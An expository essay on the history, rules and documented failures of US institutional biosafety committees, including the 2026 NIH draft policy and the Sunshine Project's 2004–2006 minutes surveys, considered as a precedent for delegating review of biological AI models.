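# Institutional biosafety committees as a precedent for delegating review of biological AI models

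## Why the United States left genetic engineering review to local committees

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews and approves work with engineered genetic material for the research institution that sets it up or hires it. In the United States, an institution needs one if it takes money for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. The committee applies the NIH Guidelines, safety rules first issued in 1976 that institutions must follow under the terms of their NIH grants, not under a statute. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (2025), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the committees "the front lines of biosafety oversight". In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, but it intends to keep the committees.

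The United States delegated review of genetic engineering to local committees outside the government, while the government kept control of the rules and some power to check compliance and punish violations. This arrangement is a possible precedent for biological AI models, which are trained on biological data, such as genomes and proteins, to predict or design biological sequences or functions. Some proposals would have institutional committees or private evaluators review these models. How far the comparison holds depends partly on why the government delegated review. The record from the 1970s is more complicated than the usual story that scientists simply chose to police themselves.

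Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting segments from two sources with enzymes and joining them outside any living cell. They then put it into a host, often a bacterium, which copies the new genes along with its own as it multiplies. Biosafety means preventing accidents in this work, such as the infection of a laboratory worker, while biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse. The committees grew out of worries about accidents. NIH defended its original rules at great length in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) but wrote only one paragraph on sabotage and biological warfare.

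Risk groups rank how dangerous an agent is, from 1 to 4. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, set how strictly a laboratory must contain it. Choosing a level takes judgement, and committee members can differ. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes a New York committee debating whether a study with adeno-associated viruses belonged at level 1 or level 2.

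### From a moratorium to the 1976 Guidelines

At a conference in July 1973, researchers alarmed that they could now splice DNA across species voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy formed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University, and Berg and his colleagues published their response in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments until the hazards were clearer, and to think carefully before linking animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to set up an advisory committee. NIH created that committee, which became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), on October 7, 1974.

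The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to NIH, the 150 participants included 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 attorneys. They agreed that most of the work should proceed under containment that matched its presumed hazard, and that a few experiments should wait. Undark reports that some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and members of the public to attend, but most participants were senior scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the participants were making public policy and "making it in private", as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

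The RAC needed three drafts to turn the Asilomar principles into rules. In December 1975 its members voted item by item among the competing versions. Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH's director that year, later described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" in his *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He insisted on a public hearing, held in February 1976, and issued the Guidelines on June 23.

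The Guidelines sorted permitted experiments into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels. P1 work could happen on an open bench in an ordinary laboratory, while P4 work needed an isolated facility with air locks, showers and its own ventilation. As a biological barrier, researchers also had to use host organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. For the EK2 grade of this barrier, the cloned DNA could have no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. The Guidelines banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism.

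NIH acknowledged that it had little evidence about the hazards. It called them "purely speculative" and wrote that confidence in the Guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". This was a reason to put experts in charge, since nobody else had better evidence, but it did not by itself justify leaving review to local experts. In 1976, NIH largely did not give them that authority.

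The local bodies of that year, then called institutional biohazards committees, only had to certify annually that a laboratory's facilities, procedures and training were adequate. They did not have to determine what level of containment an experiment required. NIH modeled them on the boards that review research on human subjects, according to NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, a summary of a December 2001 conference. Some commenters on the draft wanted the committees to determine containment as well, but the RAC objected, arguing that NIH's own grant reviewers would provide the necessary scrutiny and keep standards uniform. As a compromise, Fredrickson decided that NIH would neither require committees to set containment levels nor forbid them to do so. Under the procedures that NIH staff drew up, the grant reviewers would make their own assessment of every project, and a new Office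 of Recombinant DNA Activities would have to clear it before NIH released any money.

Researchers had wanted national review. Fredrickson recalled that American scientists "did not want local committees to second-guess their experimental protocols" and felt more comfortable with panels of their peers in Bethesda, where NIH has its headquarters. The historian Susan Wright has written that the system's goal was self-governance. If so, scientists at first took this to mean governance by other scientists at the national level, and they rejected nearly all control by their own universities.

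### Reasons for avoiding a regulator, and the objection to NIH

The United States first decided to do without a statute and a regulator, and later let local committees approve experiments that NIH had previously approved itself. Accounts of this period tend to conflate the two decisions.

In its draft impact statement, NIH considered having a national committee judge every project individually before funding, without any guidelines. It thought this would take enormous time and resources, that knowledgeable people would be hard to find for what amounted to a full-time job, and that the process would bypass local input. NIH also considered legislation, which would cover everybody in the same way. It weighed that advantage against the cost of new administrative machinery, the time Congress would need, and the rigidity of law in a field where containment rules "will surely require timely revision".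 The 2001 NIH summary gives a further reason for local review, which seems to me too obvious to have needed stating in 1976. Containment depends on the building, the equipment and staff training, and judging those takes direct knowledge of the site.

The Guidelines were slow to change at first, even though flexibility had been an argument for rules without the force of law. Fredrickson conceded that the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had written no procedure for revising them, so they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science moved on. A statute might have taken even longer to revise.

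On June 23, 1976, the day Fredrickson released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people present were laypeople, an exchange recorded in MIT's film of the proceedings, *Hypothetical Risk*. Undark reports that Councilmember David Clem objected that the city was relying on "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" to regulate that research without bias and enforce its own rules.

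Clem's objection is about incentives, so it does not depend on how dangerous recombinant DNA turned out to be. NIH's main penalty was to stop funding. An agency that stops funding has to interrupt work it chose to support and perhaps admit that it chose badly.

The council met again on July 7 and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a citizens' review board. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* recounts, and in February 1977 it adopted the board's advice to let the research continue under the NIH Guidelines with some local additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed at the same session. One of the additions in the Cambridge City Council ordinance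 required institutions to prepare a manual of their procedures. The citizens' board had broadly accepted NIH's safety standards, and the city gave them the force of law.

The *Petition of Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. and Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* asked the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, whose department included NIH, for public hearings and binding national regulations. The two groups objected that scientists doing the research had shaped the existing rules, and that those rules did not cover private companies and many other laboratories. They took no position on whether the safety standards were adequate.

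A government interagency committee led by Fredrickson also found that no existing statute, alone or in combination with others, clearly covered all uses of the technique. Fredrickson told a Senate subcommittee on April 6, in his *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977), that the committee wanted new legislation under which the health department would license facilities and register projects.

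Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1, then rewrote it radically. The new version took the power away from the department and provided for a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission would license research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Local committees would apparently have survived, with a third of their seats going to non-biologists who had no connection to the institution. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would oversee the local committees and whether scientists would hold a majority on that body.

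Many scientists had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules, Fields noted, and Harvard wanted federal control of standards largely because of its friction with the city of Cambridge. Scientists worried more about a patchwork of city ordinances than about a federal law until they saw what sort of law Kennedy wanted. Scientific organisations then lobbied hard against it. Fredrickson counted 12 bills on recombinant DNA in that Congress, but none created a regulator. He wrote that legislators' enthusiasm cooled progressively during 1977 and 1978.

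### How approval moved from NIH to the committees

Once a statute was no longer a prospect, the people who had asked for the central system began to tire of it. According to Fredrickson, investigators were particularly irritated that NIH had to approve every change to an ongoing project in advance. Fear of the work was also fading. The molecular biologists who wrote the first Guidelines had taken little advice from specialists in infection, who thought it improbable that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain in most common use, could become an epidemic pathogen.

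NIH published a proposed revision on July 28, 1978, released the final text in December and put it into effect on January 2, 1979. The revision exempted many experiments that reviewers now judged harmless and lowered containment for others. Local committees were now to determine the required safeguards independently and to approve certain experiments under authority delegated by NIH. According to the 2001 NIH summary, the emphasis also moved from "biohazard" to "biosafety". The department broadened the RAC's public membership at the same time. Fredrickson was pleased that responsibilities were starting to return to the research institutions, "where I believe they belong".

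A further revision followed in January 1980. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used *E. coli* K-12 as the host, and a large percentage of the investigators who worked with it no longer had to give NIH the details of their experiments, only notify their IBC. Within four years of the first Guidelines, NIH no longer routinely saw the details of much of the field's work. This happened because the experiments looked safer than people had feared and central approval was slow, although nobody had shown in the meantime that local committees were good at reviewing.

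National review lasted longest for the most novel work. Under the June 1994 Guidelines, one class of experiments still needed local committee approval, RAC review and NIH approval before starting (NIH, 1994). By then, much of the RAC's attention had gone to gene therapy, in which doctors put engineered genetic material into patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own legal authority over this work, and NIH withdrew in stages. From 1995, protocols in which neither the delivery method nor the target disease was novel went to the FDA without RAC review (NIH, 1996). In a 1997 notice, NIH set out its director's plan to leave approval of gene transfer experiments to the FDA, though the RAC continued to discuss protocols.

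In 2018 NIH proposed to stop receiving gene therapy protocols and to "modify the roles and responsibilities" of the RAC, arguing that the reporting duplicated what other regulators already required. According to *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020), NIH had already reduced the committee's power in 2016, it finalized the 2018 proposal in April 2019, and a successor committee first met that December. It advises on emerging technologies in general and does not review individual experiments.

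Edward Hammond, an activist who has criticised the IBC system for years, somewhat overstates the change when he concludes that local committees became the first and last reviewers in practically every case. Gene therapy trials still go to the FDA. He himself lists other exceptions, including a federal group for research on potential pandemic pathogens, and a July 2026 policy has since created a new national body to review potential dangerous gain-of-function research. But he is right that committees reviewing ordinary laboratory work lost a way to seek national review. A committee that was unsure about an experiment could once ask the RAC to consider it in public. After 2019 it could not, and a member outvoted by the rest of the committee had no national body to turn to.

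### How many committees there are

NIH had about 450 registered IBCs at the end of 2001. Universities and medical schools had 52% of them, industry 27%, hospitals and clinics 10%, government facilities 7% and private research institutes 4%. Undark reports that Hammond wrote to 390 committees across the country in 2004 to ask for their minutes. That figure counts only the committees he contacted, so it isn't evidence that the system had shrunk. By 2022, according to Undark, virtually every research university had to maintain a committee, as did many biotechnology companies and hospitals.

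## What a committee decides and what NIH keeps

NIH decides in advance which experiments a committee may approve alone. The current Guidelines, last amended in April 2024 (NIH 2024), divide experiments into six categories. In practice these amount to four tiers, depending on whose approval the investigator needs and when.

### The current tiers

A small group of experiments needs approval from both NIH and the committee before work starts, and NIH sets the containment for them. Some would give a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, when this could make a disease harder to control. NIH's director decides on these after publishing the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment. Others involve cloning the genes for the most potent toxins, and NIH staff decide on those with outside experts.

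The committee alone approves a much larger group of experiments, again before they begin. These include most work that puts engineered genetic material into agents from risk groups 2 to 4, many experiments on whole animals, and cultures of more than 10 litres. They also include all work with gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Gene transfer into people also needs the committee's approval, along with clearance from regulators such as the FDA.

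For experiments that fit no other category, all of which can run at biosafety level 1, the investigator can notify the committee when work begins. The committee must still review and approve the project afterwards, as NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* (2009) explained. At William & Mary, an investigator can get conditional approval between meetings, but only a convened meeting can give formal approval, according to the university's *IBC Meeting & Protocol Update*.

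Exempt experiments need no registration. They include work with unmodified DNA that stays outside any cell, organism or virus, and types of experiment that the NIH director has judged to pose no significant risk.

A committee also cannot authorise an experiment that the Guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment for it. It generally needs NIH's permission to use less containment than the Guidelines specify. In a table comparing the current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) states this permission requirement without exceptions, which isn't quite right. Committees can already lower containment themselves for some cloning in harmless microbes and for one narrow class of influenza experiments.

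Within these limits the committee has real discretion, but mostly over whether a particular laboratory is fit to do a particular piece of work.

### Who sits on the committee, and who answers for what

A committee must have at least five members who together can assess the research and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. NIH suggests local health officials or people active in environmental concerns for these seats. Some kinds of research have further requirements, such as a member who understands the containment of plants or large animals. NIH also recommends including a member of the laboratory technical staff. Each year the institution sends NIH a list of the members with short biographies, and NIH approves the membership.

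NIH has no rule on how many members must attend a meeting. According to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, many committees require a simple majority, and NIH recommends that at least one unaffiliated member be present. Because the recommendation isn't binding, three employees on a committee of five could approve a colleague's project with neither unaffiliated member present.

Responsibility for safety is divided among several people, but the institution is accountable for the whole arrangement, including the committee's effectiveness. It must train everyone involved, decide whether staff need health monitoring, and report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days. It must also appoint a biosafety officer if it works at biosafety level 3 or 4, grows engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres, or uses gene drives. The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories,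 investigates accidents and advises researchers. Other institutions do not need an officer, but the draft policy of August 2026 would require them to assign the officer's duties to someone else.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, has most of the daily responsibility. Investigators choose the precautions, train and supervise their staff, correct mistakes, and must get any required approval before starting or changing work. NIH acknowledges how much it relies on them in the Guidelines, where it writes that safe conduct "depends on the individual conducting such activities".

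### One protocol from submission to amendment

The investigator makes the first risk assessment, starting with the risk group of the parent agent and then considering what the inserted sequences do, how staff will handle the material, how the agent spreads and whether a treatment exists. The investigator then proposes a biosafety level, which may be higher or lower than the risk group number. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed its field before writing to NIH about reform, and one respondent complained that people now treat risk groups and biosafety levels as interchangeable.

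The investigator also makes the first decision about which tier a project belongs to. An investigator who wrongly believes a project is exempt may never tell the committee about it. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014) makes the institution responsible for ensuring that investigators classify their work correctly, but doesn't specify how. Many institutions have researchers register all projects, including exempt ones, and ask the biosafety officer or the committee's chair to check the classification.

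For work that needs prior approval, the investigator files a registration document describing the source and nature of the genetic material, the organism that will carry it, any protein the researchers plan to produce, and the planned containment. The committee then considers the project at a scheduled meeting. Under Colorado State University's *Submission Deadlines*, a project submitted by February 25 goes to the March 11 meeting, while one submitted a day later goes to the April 8 meeting.

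NIH lets each institution decide which members read a project closely before the meeting. Members can exchange documents and comments by email, but they have to vote at a meeting, held in person or by phone or video, so that someone can keep minutes and the public can attend. NIH encourages investigators to attend too, particularly when the work is novel or complicated. Members who are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it may provide information but may not take part in the decision.

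NIH (2026) published a draft template for minutes alongside its draft policy, and the template shows what a full discussion should cover. For each project, the committee records an overview, the risky steps and the precautions, the staff's training, any health requirements such as vaccination, and the biosafety level, and then votes. The template has sample motions to approve the project as it stands, to approve it with conditions, and to defer it until the investigator supplies more information. It has no sample motion to reject a project, although committees can reject one. The samples are only illustrations, but they suggest that NIH expects committees to fix most projects rather than refuse them.

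NIH recommends a formal mechanism for checking that a committee's conditions are met. In its example, a biosafety officer inspects the safety cabinets before laboratory staff may begin work.

The committee continues to oversee a project after approving it. If the investigator wants to change the source of the DNA or the host organism, for instance, the committee must review the change. It must also review ongoing work periodically. The current Guidelines set no expiry date for approvals, though NIH recommends that institutions set one. The draft policy would limit approvals to three years, after which the investigator would have to submit the project again.

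### Questions outside the committee's remit

NIH requires the review to cover the containment level, the facilities, the procedures and practices, and the training and expertise of the staff. These all affect whether the laboratory can do the work without an accident. NIH does not ask the committee to assess whether somebody else could misuse the results, whether publishing them would spread dangerous knowledge, or whether the likely benefits justify the risk.

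NIH has deliberately left misuse out of the review it requires of committees. In 2009 it told them that the government had proposed a possible future role for them in "dual use" research, which is legitimate work that others could turn to harm, but that their responsibilities had not changed for the time being. When NIH proposed in 2018 to end the RAC's review of gene therapy, it also proposed rewording the Guidelines' statement of purpose to clarify that they focus on biosafety. Institutions can give their committees extra duties, and some may well have added misuse, but NIH's rules don't require it.

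The government handles misuse and the most dangerous research through separate policies. The latest, from July 2026, prohibits certain research abroad and what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that could make a biological agent more dangerous. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research that might meet that definition stays paused until NIH decides how to apply the policy.

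The draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) moves slightly towards security. Committee members would need to be able to choose biosecurity measures "when appropriate". But the central task would still be to estimate the likelihood and severity of an accidental exposure or release.

NIH's rules have never required committees to judge what a stranger might later do with the work they review. This is probably the biggest gap in the precedent for biological AI models, because that risk is a much greater worry than an accident in the building where developers train a model. The draft's definition of a novel agent includes organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". A committee would therefore review such an organism when a researcher proposed to work with it in a laboratory, but it would have no duty to review the model that designed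 it.

### The draft policy's tiers

NIH took comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and had apparently not published a final version by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after the final version is published, and the current Guidelines apply until then.

The table sets the main categories side by side. It leaves out some special cases.

| Who has to approve | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH Biosafety Policy |
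|---|---|---|
| NIH and the committee, before the start | Certain transfers of drug resistance; cloning genes for the most potent toxins; most requests to lower containment | Novel, emerging or zoonotic agents with no risk group or recommended containment; first requests to lower containment for risk group 3 and 4 agents; first requests to take gene drive organisms below level 2 |
| The full committee, before the start | Most engineered agents in risk groups 2 to 4; many animal experiments; gene drives; gene transfer into people | Unmodified agents in risk groups 3 and 4; most genetically modified organisms; requests to lower containment for risk group 2; some clinical trials |
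| One member or a subgroup, before the start | Not permitted | Unmodified risk group 2 agents; modified risk group 1 agents; reporter and low-risk genes in certain carriers; well-characterised cell lines; minor amendments |
| The full committee, after notice at the start | Remaining work that can run at level 1 | No such tier |
| Nobody | Listed exemptions | Unmodified risk group 1 agents; modified plants |

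A zoonotic agent is one that researchers reasonably suspect can pass from animals to people. The containment recommendations come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a federal safety manual. Reserving unclassified agents for NIH is a smaller change than it looks, because committees already have to wait for NIH when the Guidelines don't cover an experiment.

The larger change at the top of the table is that the draft's list of research needing NIH's approval omits drug resistance and toxin genes. Work with the toxins under the strictest federal controls would go to the full committee, and work with other toxins could go to a single member. The list is not exhaustive, and other federal rules may still cover some of this research, but NIH would be giving up an approval power that the current rules state explicitly. Some microbiologists had asked for a shift in this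 direction. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), on a discussion with members of the American Society for Microbiology, records a suggestion to give biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments, as well as the view that some toxin work is closer to chemical safety than to biosafety.

NIH currently holds that a subgroup cannot approve research on behalf of the whole committee, because the committee is responsible for reviewing everything the Guidelines cover and should do so only at a meeting with a quorum. The draft would allow what NIH calls "delegated review", in which one member or a few could approve the listed lower-risk work or refer it to the full committee. They would have to notify the committee of each approval when they grant it, and the approval would appear in the minutes of the next meeting.

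The argument for the change is that members who spend a meeting on routine cloning have less time for a project that could hurt somebody. ABSA International asked for a tiered system for this reason, but wanted to go further than NIH has. Its proposal would have let designated members approve familiar work with modified risk group 2 agents, and even the infection of animals at level 2, under criteria written by each committee. The draft keeps most modified risk group 2 work with the full committee and has NIH write the list of work that doesn't need full committee review.

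There are drawbacks, even for low-risk work. The two community members would have no part in these decisions unless a committee chose one of them as a reviewer. The work may have started by the time the full committee reads about an approval, and the draft does not specify whether the committee could then reverse the approval. The draft also sets no qualifications for the reviewer beyond committee membership. One respondent to ABSA International's survey, who wanted stronger committees, warned against an administrator with no laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals without external oversight. The draft's reporting rule partly addresses this concern, but only if the other members read the list.

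### Three cases under both sets of rules

Suppose an investigator wants to put a harmless reporter gene, a marker whose product is easy to detect, into a harmless laboratory microbe. Under the current Guidelines, the project is exempt if the host is one of the standard strains on NIH's exemption list and no exception applies. Otherwise, it will usually fall into the notice tier, so the investigator can start on the day they submit the form.

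Under the draft, the same project appears to need approval from at least one committee member before it starts. That approval would be quick, but the work now needs no prior approval, and NIH presents the policy as "removing red tape for low-risk research". The draft is not entirely consistent about whether it covers such work. It applies only to research with a known or potential risk to human health, and it defines a biological agent as something that causes human disease. Yet its list for single-member or subgroup review includes modified agents from risk group 1, which by NIH's definition don't cause disease in healthy adults. An institution could argue that the policy doesn't cover a harmless gene in a harmless host. ABSA International's proposal was clearer because it put low-risk reporter genes in a bottom tier, where registration alone might be enough.

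Suppose the investigator wants to modify a moderate-risk agent from risk group 2, which causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Under both sets of rules, the full committee must review the project before it starts, and the usual containment is biosafety level 2. The committee's work on the day of the vote would be much the same under either set.

The differences come before and after it. If the change would add a drug resistance that could compromise treatment, NIH's director must approve it today, but the draft doesn't specifically require this. If the investigator argues that the altered agent is safe enough for level 1, the request now generally goes to NIH, but under the draft the committee could grant it. Once the project is running, the draft would let a single committee member approve a minor amendment that now has to wait for a meeting. In this middle range, each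 change in the draft gives local reviewers more authority.

**Lower containment for a weakened high-risk agent.** The last investigator wants to work at containment level 2 with a weakened version of a risk group 3 agent, which normally calls for level 3. Under the current NIH Guidelines, a strain that has irreversibly lost what made it dangerous may qualify for lower containment. But apart from the narrow influenza exception, the committee can't make that decision and can only support a request to NIH.

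Under the draft, NIH would still decide the first such request. The committee's chair or the biosafety officer would submit the committee's risk assessment, a description of the changes to the agent, and data showing that the changed agent is weaker. NIH would then set the minimum containment, and the committee could still require more. In June 2026, in slides for a public listening session, NIH (2026) was still asking for views on how these requests should be reviewed, so this part of the draft may be less settled than the rest.

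NIH would publish its decision, and a full committee could then approve later research with an agent that NIH had already cleared for lower containment. This would save NIH from answering the same question many times. But the committee would have to decide whether its own weakened strain is the one NIH cleared or only resembles it, and the draft gives no test for that. For drug resistance experiments, NIH's staff currently make a similar judgment, deciding whether a new proposal is equivalent to one the director has already approved.

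## Inactive and closed committees: what requests for minutes showed

All of these rules depend on the committee meeting, but for decades NIH had no routine way to check whether committees met. Institutions sent it a list of members every year, but it did not collect minutes, as Field reported in *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, a 2005 article in The Chronicle of Higher Education. A committee that had never met could still be on NIH's register. The Guidelines did require institutions to give their minutes to anyone who asked, and Edward Hammond began requesting them in January 2004.

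### The 2004 requests

Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group he co-founded in 1999 to campaign against biological weapons. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government put billions into biodefence, and many more laboratories began working with dangerous pathogens. Hammond told Undark that he had wanted information about weapons research and had not set out to expose weaknesses in biosafety.

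Hammond faxed nearly 400 universities, companies, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories to ask for the minutes of their biosafety committees' last two meetings and whether they were registered to handle select agents, the microbes and toxins under the strictest federal controls. Biosafety officers debated on mailing lists whether to answer him, and one vowed to reply only if NIH ordered it. By late March, 70% of the institutions had responded. Hammond sent dozens of reminders, and on May 3 he filed his first complaint with NIH, asking it to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not replied.

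According to Field, 82% of public universities, 79% of private universities and 45% of biotechnology companies eventually replied to his requests for minutes. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that recorded the review of research protocols. The rest could not or would not show that their committees had reviewed anything.

The Sunshine Project published its findings later that year as *Mandate for Failure*. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, a summary in the student newspaper The UCSD Guardian, gives a much harsher figure, that fewer than 5% of 439 committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight. That was the Sunshine Project's own grade for openness, and its sample included companies as well as universities. Most universities could show at least some reviewing, so the figure does not mean that 95% of the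 committees were idle.

### Missing meetings and missing records

Utah State University had one of the clearest cases of a committee that existed only on paper. Its virology institute advertised a large collection of biological weapons agents. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007), submitted to a House subcommittee, reports that the university said its committee had approved at least 48 projects before the committee was organised. The committee held its first meeting, an emergency one, after Hammond requested its minutes. At that meeting, the leaders gave members a list of projects the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years.

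The University of Georgia's biosafety committee was responsible for research at a nearby federal poultry laboratory, where scientists had begun to reconstruct the major genes of the 1918 pandemic influenza strain. When Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review of that work in 2003, he learned that no review had taken place. As far as he could tell, the committee first met on March 23, 2006, a few days after he had asked for its minutes again. At that meeting, the members introduced themselves and discussed a biosafety committee's responsibilities.

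The University of South Carolina could produce evidence of only two meetings in its committee's history, one in July 2004 and the other more than a year later. Members discussed Hammond's requests for their minutes at both meetings.

Other institutions told Field that their committees had worked but had not left the kind of record Hammond wanted.

| Institution | Record it could produce | Its explanation |
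|---|---|---|
| Tulane University | No minutes | Members did their business by telephone and email until 2004 |
| Rockefeller University | One set of minutes for January 2000 to July 2004 | The committee reviewed 161 protocols in that time, mostly by email, and disclosure rules did not cover the electronic record |
| Medical College of Wisconsin | A pile of approval letters | The committee reviewed 222 protocols between January 2001 and June 2004 without meeting in person |
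| Emory University | Minutes of three meetings, with no reviews of proposed research | Reviews took place, but not before the full committee or at a formal meeting |
| Medical College of Georgia | Minutes mainly about administration | Staff left out the protocols to keep researchers anonymous |
| University of Hawaii at Manoa | Minutes of two meetings | The biosafety officer later acknowledged writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project |

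Whether a committee counts as inactive can depend on the definition, as at Rockefeller. Hammond told Congress that the university's committee had met once in 2003, to review a single project, and before that in 1998. The university counted 161 protocol reviews over roughly the same years. Both accounts could be accurate, because Hammond was counting meetings.

The Guidelines did not specify how a committee should meet. Allan Shipp, the outreach director of the NIH office then in charge of the system, said that members still had to convene so that there would be minutes and public access. Meeting also matters for safety, a reason he did not give, because members who send in their approvals separately may never hear each other's doubts. Without a meeting, one person can also easily end up making the committee's decisions. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing chair, a junior faculty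 member, wrote that he had reviewed and approved every protocol of the past year himself.

NIH said in 2005 that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. That is plausible for the universities that voted by email but hard to accept for Utah State or Georgia, because the Guidelines cannot be read as allowing a university to have no committee. NIH sent two memoranda to clarify its expectations, and some practices changed quickly. Tulane and Rockefeller began to meet in person, Emory's full committee began to vote, and the Medical College of Wisconsin scheduled its first face-to-face meeting. Hammond later told Congress that his roughly 150 complaints had not significantly improved the system. That may be true of the system as a whole, but his requests, or the guidance NIH issued after them, seem to have had some effect at these four universities.

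The best-documented failure was at The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, which later became the Venter Institute. It had about 400 research employees, and its committee had met twice by the time Hammond complained to NIH in July 2004. NIH wrote to the institute that October, and Hammond later obtained the correspondence under the Freedom of Information Act. In its reply, the institute acknowledged that it had first received NIH money for recombinant DNA work in 1996 and that for some years its committee "did not formally meet". It had found nine projects that nobody had properly registered or reviewed, and it asserted that another 116 genetic engineering projects had not needed review.

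The committee reviewed the nine projects in January 2005, and at least five turned out to involve genetic material from biological weapons agents, including the bacterium that causes plague. NIH accepted this and closed the case. Hammond conceded that none of the projects involved large quantities of pathogens. But the evidence in this case is the institute's own admission rather than a campaigner's interpretation of a refusal, and the institute had a strong reason to present the facts in the best light because it was answering to the agency that could stop its funding.

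It also matters for any plan to delegate review of biological AI models, because a government that keeps only a list of approved reviewers will not know which of them are doing any reviews.

### The 2006 survey

Hammond contacted the committees again in 2006, this time requesting three years of minutes. The Sunshine Project (2006) gave institutions about six weeks to answer and warned that it would file a formal complaint with NIH against any committee that did not. Hammond worked on the data with Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, and they published a peer-reviewed paper on the committees in 2008. He gave Congress counts from the survey in October 2007, while the paper was in press.

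The two of them picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or higher. They then searched public databases for federal grants to those institutions that appeared to need that level of containment, and looked for each grant's project in the committee's minutes. They found no such grants at 32 institutions. At the other 68, the results were as follows:

| Grants whose review appeared in the minutes | Institutions |
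|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Half or more | 11 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |

Hammond told Congress that it was impossible to match grants fully to reviews in 98% of the laboratories. That percentage includes the 32 institutions where he had nothing to match. Without them, the figure is still 97% (66 of 68).

The survey is good evidence that the public could not verify the reviews, but much poorer evidence of how many reviews never happened, because a missing match could have other causes. Only 27% of the institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, and only 12% routinely described the host and the carrier used to move the genes. A committee could therefore have reviewed a plague project thoroughly without an outsider being able to recognise it in the minutes. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, which was all the Guidelines required,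 so they would not have reviewed a project with an unmodified pathogen. The researchers also had to judge from a database entry whether a grant needed high containment.

Hammond was also a campaigner who wanted binding rules, and the dozen or so institutions he described at length to Congress were the worst he had found rather than a representative sample. He told the subcommittee that only "a relatively small number" of committees regularly met and reviewed research. His own 2004 results do not support this, because well over half of the universities had sent him minutes that included reviews, although some of those minutes may have recorded a committee's only meeting in years.

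Several others reached similar conclusions, but mostly without separate evidence. At the same hearing, Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, called the committee system's problems "significant and systemic" (*Written Testimony of Alan M Pearson*, 2007). In a talk at Stanford University the next February, Race drew on several years of survey data from hundreds of institutions and called for the system to be improved or replaced immediately, according to a notice from the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (*Institutional Biosafety Committees*, 2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) reported, without endorsing it, some outside experts' view that the committees did not review research rigorously enough to take on wider duties.

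Biosafety professionals who spoke to Undark disliked Hammond's manner but acknowledged that he had identified real problems. David Gillum, chief safety officer at Arizona State University and a former president of ABSA International, told the magazine that "a lot of what he's saying makes sense".

### Virginia Tech and New York

Soon after Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, NIH determined that the committee was not functioning properly. NIH made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus.

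Researchers sent their proposals to Virginia Tech's committee, but Adelman, who later became its chair, told Undark that it "wasn't really reviewing things well" and that investigators had grown used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". As chair, he read protocols of 50 to 100 pages, assigned them to members with the right expertise, and sent them to someone at another university when nobody on campus knew the pathogen. Some investigators resented the change. A request for minutes would have immediately exposed the failure at Utah State but might not have exposed the one at Virginia Tech, because a committee that approves every proposal with little review still has dates, attendance and votes to record.

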